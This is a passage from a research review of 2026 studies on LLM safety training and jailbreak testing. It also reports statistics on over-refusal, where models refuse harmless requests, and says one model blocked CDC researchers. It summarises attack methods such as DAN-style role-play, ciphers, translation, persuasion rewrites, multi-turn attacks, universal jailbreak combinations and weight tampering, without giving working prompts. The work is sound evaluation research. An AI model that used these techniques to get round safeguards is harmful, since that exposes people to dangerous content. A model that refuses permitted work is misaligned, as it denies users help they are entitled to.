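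How well a model's safety survives later fine-tuning also depends on the original safety method, and a model that looks safe at release can lose nearly all of its protection. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took versions of Llama 3 8B without refusal and made them safe again by training them against probes that read their activations. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, one of these models' scores for harmful answers rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has conventional refusal training, scored only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

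Developers can try to prevent the loss by mixing old safety examples into the new data. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three harmless tasks in a row: programming, summarising German texts and answering science questions. In one condition, they added 500 examples from WildJailbreak to each task and trained each model on the supplied answers. In another, they used the same examples but trained each model to keep the word probabilities it had before the tasks. The table shows averages over three task orders. The harmless requests looked dangerous.

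| Condition | Mistral 7B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless refused | Llama 3 8B: harmful answered | Llama 3 8B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and original probabilities | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

After training on the tasks alone, both models answered more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. Training on the supplied answers almost eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless ones. Keeping the original probabilities preserved most of each model's existing behaviour, which is useful only if that behaviour was already good.

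Scores on the three tasks were similar in every condition that included them, so a company that checked only those scores would miss both the loss of protection and the extra refusals.

### Whether the training objective makes a difference

The studies of later training described so far used direct requests. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested jailbreak prompts too. They trained five chat models on harmless material about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and varied the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Two of their six objectives were SFT and DPO. The others were:

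- ORPO, which combines imitating example answers with a preference between answers.
- KL-regularised training, which penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a tag such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each request.
- Inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts, so that the model associates it with being asked.

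The paper writes the ORPO objective as:

loss = SFT loss − *λ* × log *σ*(*Δ*)

*Δ* is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, *σ* converts *Δ* to a number between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets the weight of the preference. If the model finds both answers equally likely, *Δ* is 0 and the added penalty is 0.69*λ*. If *Δ* rises to 3, the penalty drops to 0.05*λ*.

The researchers tested the trained models with five fixed jailbreak prompts from a standard benchmark: a DAN-style persona that overrides the rules, ordinary role-play, a prescribed cheerful opening, a request for an encyclopaedia article, and translation into Zulu. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the attacks succeeded at similar rates across the training objectives. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the rates had risen most steeply for SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO had the lowest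 attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, at 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the problems. Inoculation prompting had a slightly higher attack success rate, 9.3%, but reached 73.5% accuracy, which looks like the better trade-off.

The paper's averages support a weaker conclusion than the one in its text. Across all amounts of mathematics training, ORPO did best with an average of 6.8%, SFT was second at 8.5%, and KL-regularised training was worst at 11.5%. For the other three subjects, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. These averages could hide differences that appear only after more training, but they don't justify a general ranking. ORPO and DPO were also given unsafe answers as examples to avoid, so ORPO's advantage over SFT may come partly from this extra data.

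A separate test measured whether the models endorsed manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic statements. Endorsement increased after long training with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not with ORPO or KL-regularised training. Inoculation prompting did badly on this test although it did well against jailbreaks. Vennemeyer and colleagues trained only small sets of added weights, on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the results might differ for full training of a large model.

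### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have perfect protection and no use. Researchers call the unnecessary part of this caution over-refusal, and measure it alongside harmful compliance:

- over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests
- harmful compliance rate = harmful requests given unsafe answers ÷ all harmful requests

The harmless requests are usually ones that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

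Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.032). Airavata 7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests in one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B had rates of 0.80% and 0.16%. With only 21 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but these two cases show that frequent refusal doesn't guarantee safety.

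Over-refusal can also vary by group. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. The older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Training against hate speech had evidently taught the models to treat the group's name as a sign of harm.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) measured refusals by six commercial models in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed that it was one.

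| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |

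XSTest, an older test, is now too easy to separate these models. On the harder sets, Gemini 3 Flash refused relatively few harmless requests and nearly all the harmful ones, while Haiku 4.5 refused slightly more of the harmful requests but also many more of the harmless ones. These figures exclude requests blocked by a filter, which stopped another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard for Opus 5. Even the most cautious 2026 model refused a smaller share of OR-Bench-Hard than Llama 3 8B, which refused 72.4% of a sample from it in the sequential training experiment.

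These sets deliberately collect difficult cases. On 100,000 prompts from real conversations, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found refusal rates of 2.3% for the open model Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those refusals were probably correct, since the sample may still have contained harmful requests.

Training on jailbreak prompts tends to raise over-refusal, which researchers usually counter by including more harmless look-alikes. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) selects the prompts that most often jailbreak the model being trained and adds one harmless prompt in jailbreak style for each. The right proportion isn't obvious. In the WildJailbreak experiment on Mistral, 30% of the added examples were already harmless requests with helpful answers. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share to 50% in runs that combined their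 two methods, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points, but the model still refused about half the requests.

### Training models to reason about the policy

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment on the idea that a model might avoid both kinds of error if it considered why a request is allowed or forbidden. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a capable reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety policies, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers train a model on these examples so that it learns to identify and apply the policies without having them in every prompt. They can then use reinforcement learning to train it further.

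Reasoning may influence a model's decision to refuse less than it appears to. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models that reason before they answer. A probe could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse, using only the activations at the first token of the reasoning. For between 70% and 97% of prompts, the usual outcome was the same with reasoning on or off. Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

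The researchers also applied six safety-training methods to each of the four models. Most of these methods teach some form of reasoning about safety. None of the 24 combinations lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal. ThinkSafe, for example, cut harmful compliance in Qwen3 8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1 reduced over-refusal in GPT-OSS-20B from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use because the researchers chose difficult requests, both harmful and harmless.

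This doesn't contradict the lack of correlation across the 21 open models. Some developers may achieve a better balance than others, even if brief extra training mostly makes a given model refuse more or refuse less. Ri and colleagues also tested only additions to finished models of moderate size, not OpenAI's full training process.

Safety reasoning can also miss harm that the model has to infer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments and spread them across a long text. Two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave only safe replies when the request appeared whole. When they had to piece it together, 18% of one version's replies and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

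*PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that training a model directly on a safety policy gives a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. On a difficult set of jailbreaks, this method had the lowest attack success rate of those compared for all three models tested, cutting the rate by up to 45.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Models trained this way also refused fewer harmless requests on XSTest than models trained with the other methods. However, the leading models now make almost no mistakes on XSTest, so this advantage may not carry over to harder tests such as FalseReject.

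## What tests of 2026 models find

The comparisons of training methods used mostly small models that researchers could retrain. Outsiders can't retrain the leading commercial models or look inside them, so they can only send prompts and judge the replies. Several groups did this on a large scale in 2026.

### Old templates on new models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. The requests covered ten categories, including hate speech, cybersecurity and child safety. Franco heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

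Franco used six kinds of static template, including encodings, ciphers and DAN-style role-play, and tried all six on every request, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. For one-shot persuasion, an attacking model reworded each request once to make it sound reasonable, without seeing any replies. In the adaptive attacks, the attacking model revised its prompts in response to the replies.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
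|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 0.17% (80 successes) | 0.04% (17 successes) | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Strongest adaptive attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

There is no separate figure for DAN-style role-play, but it worked in at most about 1% of its 7,826 attempts on Opus 4.8, even if all 80 successes were its own. In Liu and colleagues' spring 2023 test, one version of the DAN prompt worked every time.

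Franco reports no success rates for direct requests, but the protection gap for static templates can't have been more than 0.17 points on either model.

Franco counts role-play among the persuasive framings, so it still works to some extent. The attacking model writes new framings for each request, whereas developers have had years to train their models against DAN and similar prompts. The near-zero rates are therefore good evidence that models resist familiar templates, but weaker evidence that they resist role-play in general.

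### What the judge panel rejected

During the attacks, a scoring model flagged 6,840 replies as apparent successes. Five models from different companies (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max) then judged each flagged reply. Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five classified it as harmful.

Franco's panel confirmed only 3,217 of the replies that the first judge had counted as jailbreaks, and rejected the other 53%. For one adaptive attack on Opus 4.8, it rejected more than five out of six.

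Four of the judges rated between 58% and 67% of the flagged replies harmful, while the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% harmful. Most of the confirmed jailbreaks therefore needed a harmful rating from all four other judges.

The ranking also depends on how many votes are required. The table combines one-shot persuasion with the adaptive attack that Franco ran in full on all three models.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
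|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every voting rule. Fable 5.1 does worst if at least three judges must agree, but Opus 4.8 does worst if one judge's vote is enough.

A panel like this can remove false successes but can't find missed ones, because it reviews only the replies the first scorer flagged. Nobody has checked its verdicts by hand on a large scale, but Franco read a small sample of the unanimous ones. About a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal or a warning, then supplied the harmful content anyway. A judge that gave too much weight to the opening would have counted those as refusals.

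### Why the newest model was not the most robust

Under the four-vote rule, attacks succeeded three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, the model it replaced. Part of the difference comes from empty replies, which can't be harmful and so lower the attack success rate. Fable 5 returned text in only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8.

| Success rate among attempts that drew a reply | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
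|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Adaptive attack | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Leaving out the empty replies removes most of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under the adaptive attack, but under persuasion Fable 5.1 is still almost 14 times as vulnerable. Franco concludes that Fable 5.1 is weaker against persuasion, while Fable 5's advantage against adaptive attacks came mostly from not replying.

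This correction is flawed because the three models didn't answer the same prompts. If exactly the prompts that would have worked on Fable 5 were blocked, the remaining replies would make the model look more resistant to persuasion than it is.

The attacking model also changed. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a modified version of Qwen3 32B, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a modified Qwen3.8 27B. If the newer attacker wrote better prompts, Fable 5.1 faced a harder test.

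Franco doubts that a better attacker explains the result, because it should have helped about equally with both kinds of attack. That assumption is questionable, since a better writer might well make more difference to one-shot persuasion. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on getting the wording right the first time, while an adaptive attack gives a mediocre writer more chances. Franco's stronger argument is that the adaptive attack's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, which a better attacker can't explain. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so, and considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size.

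The models also failed on different subjects. Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies to 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 was weakest on child safety and cybersecurity, and Fable 5 did worse than the other two on misinformation.

Anthropic's own tests also suggest that the new version was not safer in every respect. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. In its September 2026 report on the two, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5's.

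### Filters outside the model

A model that declines a request normally writes a refusal, so if no reply comes back, something other than the model may have stopped it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with new classifiers, which it describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and keep the main model from responding. Such classifiers can screen inputs, outputs or both.

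With classifiers in place, a harmful answer has to get past two obstacles:

P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(model would write it) × P(classifiers miss it, given that the model would write it)

Here are two invented systems:

| System | Model would write a harmful answer | Classifiers miss it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| B | 0.2% | 100% (there are none) | 0.2% |

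Someone who sees only the replies would measure the same attack success rate for both systems. But safety fine-tuning accounts for nearly all the blocking in system B, while in system A it lets a fifth of the requests through. If an attacker found a way around the classifiers, the success rate against system A would rise to 20%.

Franco's test is a black-box test of this kind, so it can't show how much of the result comes from Anthropic's training and how much from its classifiers. Franco notes that the study doesn't model output filters and other production safeguards. But the prompts went through a hosted service, and Anthropic's classifiers may have been running behind it. Some of the empty replies could also have been technical failures.

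Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards as strong on cybersecurity and biology. In Franco's test, jailbreak attempts on cybersecurity topics succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. Classifiers aimed at cybersecurity would produce this pattern, but so would additional training on the same subject. Fewer than a tenth of Franco's requests concerned cybersecurity, so such classifiers can't explain most of the empty replies unless they also reacted to other subjects or to the form of the prompts.

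After the US government's intervention in June 2026, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an additional classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique that had prompted the intervention. This result covers a single technique that Anthropic already knew about, and an attacker who varied the technique might do better.

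Fable and Mythos share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Using the same prompts on both would be the clearest test, because any difference in success rates would come from the safeguards. Franco tested only the Fable versions.

Jordan's August 2026 test of Opus 5 showed that classifiers also block harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers, which trigger more readily than Opus 5's, will continue to block some harmless uses. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

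Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to produce fewer of these false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. This may be one reason Fable 5.1 answered more of Franco's prompts. If so, part of its higher attack success rate comes from a change that also made it more useful.

Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is compatible with Franco's figure of 8.19%, because Franco counted every harmful reply, including insults and violent fiction, while a severity rating presumably depends on how much damage a jailbreak would allow.

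### Closed models from four developers

Franco's results for static templates don't apply to every leading model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested only static attacks. They tested closed models (those whose weights are not public) from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, using harmful requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

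The researchers collected 67 techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. They then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester put together. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

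| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives for the last two models are lower limits for an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. If a universal jailbreak exists for either model, finding it with those tools would probably cost more.

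Static prompts therefore still work on some leading models, at least when the wording is new. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The counts are probably too low, because in a hand-labelled sample the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. A model with a count of zero may still have answered some requests, since a combination that worked on 60% of the requests in each area wouldn't count.

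In Jordan's August test of direct harmful requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different requests, and Jordan counted refusals, so a safe answer that wasn't a refusal would have lowered a model's score. Even so, a high refusal rate on direct requests didn't guarantee protection against jailbreaks.

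Timm and colleagues also found that ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Like Fable 5.1, Grok 4.5 was safer on one subject but not overall.

Timm and colleagues note that companies hosting closed models usually add defences beyond the model's safety training. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore results for the whole system a customer uses, including any such defences.

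### Single prompts and longer conversations

Most of these tests send one prompt and judge one reply. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), who work for the networking company Cisco, compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. In their results for 15 closed models, which Cisco published in May 2026, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations.

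| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Attacks through conversation succeeded more often than single prompts against most models. Against Amazon's three Nova models, single prompts succeeded much more often, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversation. Both columns measure attacks, so the difference between them isn't a protection gap. The two parts of the study also used different sets of prompts, so the choice of topics may explain some of the difference.

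Grok 4.1 Fast allows a cleaner comparison because the same model took the same test with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Turning it on roughly halved the success rate of jailbreaks in conversation, from 88.30% to 43.47%. A customer might choose a setting for speed or cost without knowing that it affects safety.

Role-play was the most successful of the five conversational strategies, with a success rate of 29.89% across all the models. The least successful strategy had a rate of 20.04%, so the choice of strategy mattered far less than the choice of model. Role-play's lead is still another sign that it works better when the attacker can adapt it than when it is a fixed template.

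Conley and Chang recommend that developers report separate results for single prompts and conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already reports separate evaluations of static and multi-turn jailbreaks.

### What persistent people can get

A success rate counts each attempt separately, but a determined person keeps trying. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators got all four to provide information for planning an attack, and used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. They spent less than 12 hours on each platform.

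The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO's investigators got past these measures with common techniques. A model's refusal can't suspend an account, so at least some of these safeguards were outside the model. GAO reports one outcome per platform and no success rate, so its tests show that a persistent user could succeed in spring 2026 but not how often.

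The time an attack takes is also a measure of protection. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports such times in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around 2025. Testers broke every system they tried, but the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. That improvement would not show in the success rate, which was 100% both times. Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, which suggests that resistance depends mostly on the work developers put into it.

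In a March 2026 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, chatbots helped with harmful requests about 75% of the time without any jailbreak template. A template could therefore raise that rate by at most about 25 percentage points.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters, so tests of these models come closer to measuring safety fine-tuning alone. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them for MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. It used 264 harmful requests, each made both directly and inside static jailbreak prompts, so its results do give a protection gap.

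On average, the models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of direct requests and 18.65% of requests with a jailbreak, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models and close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave unsafe replies less often with a jailbreak than without one.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. The models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may have refused because they recognised the jailbreak rather than the harm. The automated judges could also be responsible, since they tended to classify safe replies as unsafe. GPT-3.5 also had a negative gap in November 2023, apparently because it recognised the templates.

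The gap also depended on the subject:

| Subject | Unsafe replies, direct request | Unsafe replies, jailbreak prompt | Protection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

As with GPT-4 in 2023, jailbreak prompts had the largest effect where the models were most careful to begin with.

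Role-play and templates were among the most effective kinds of attack on these eight models. This seems to contradict Franco's results, but the two sets of models come from different developers. MLCommons also keeps its exact prompts secret, partly so that developers can't train against them, while Franco's static templates included some of the best-known jailbreaks.

The best results come from closed models, but the ranges for closed and open-weight models mostly overlap, so a closed model isn't necessarily safer. In an earlier Cisco test of open-weight models, attacks in conversation succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. The range for the 15 closed models was 7.89% to 88.30%. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, a closed model, offered less protection than the best open-weight model.

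The larger difference is that someone who has downloaded a model can change its weights, and no filter on a company's server can prevent it. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) describes how researchers there and at FAR.AI tampered with 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, so an attacker would no longer need a jailbreak prompt.
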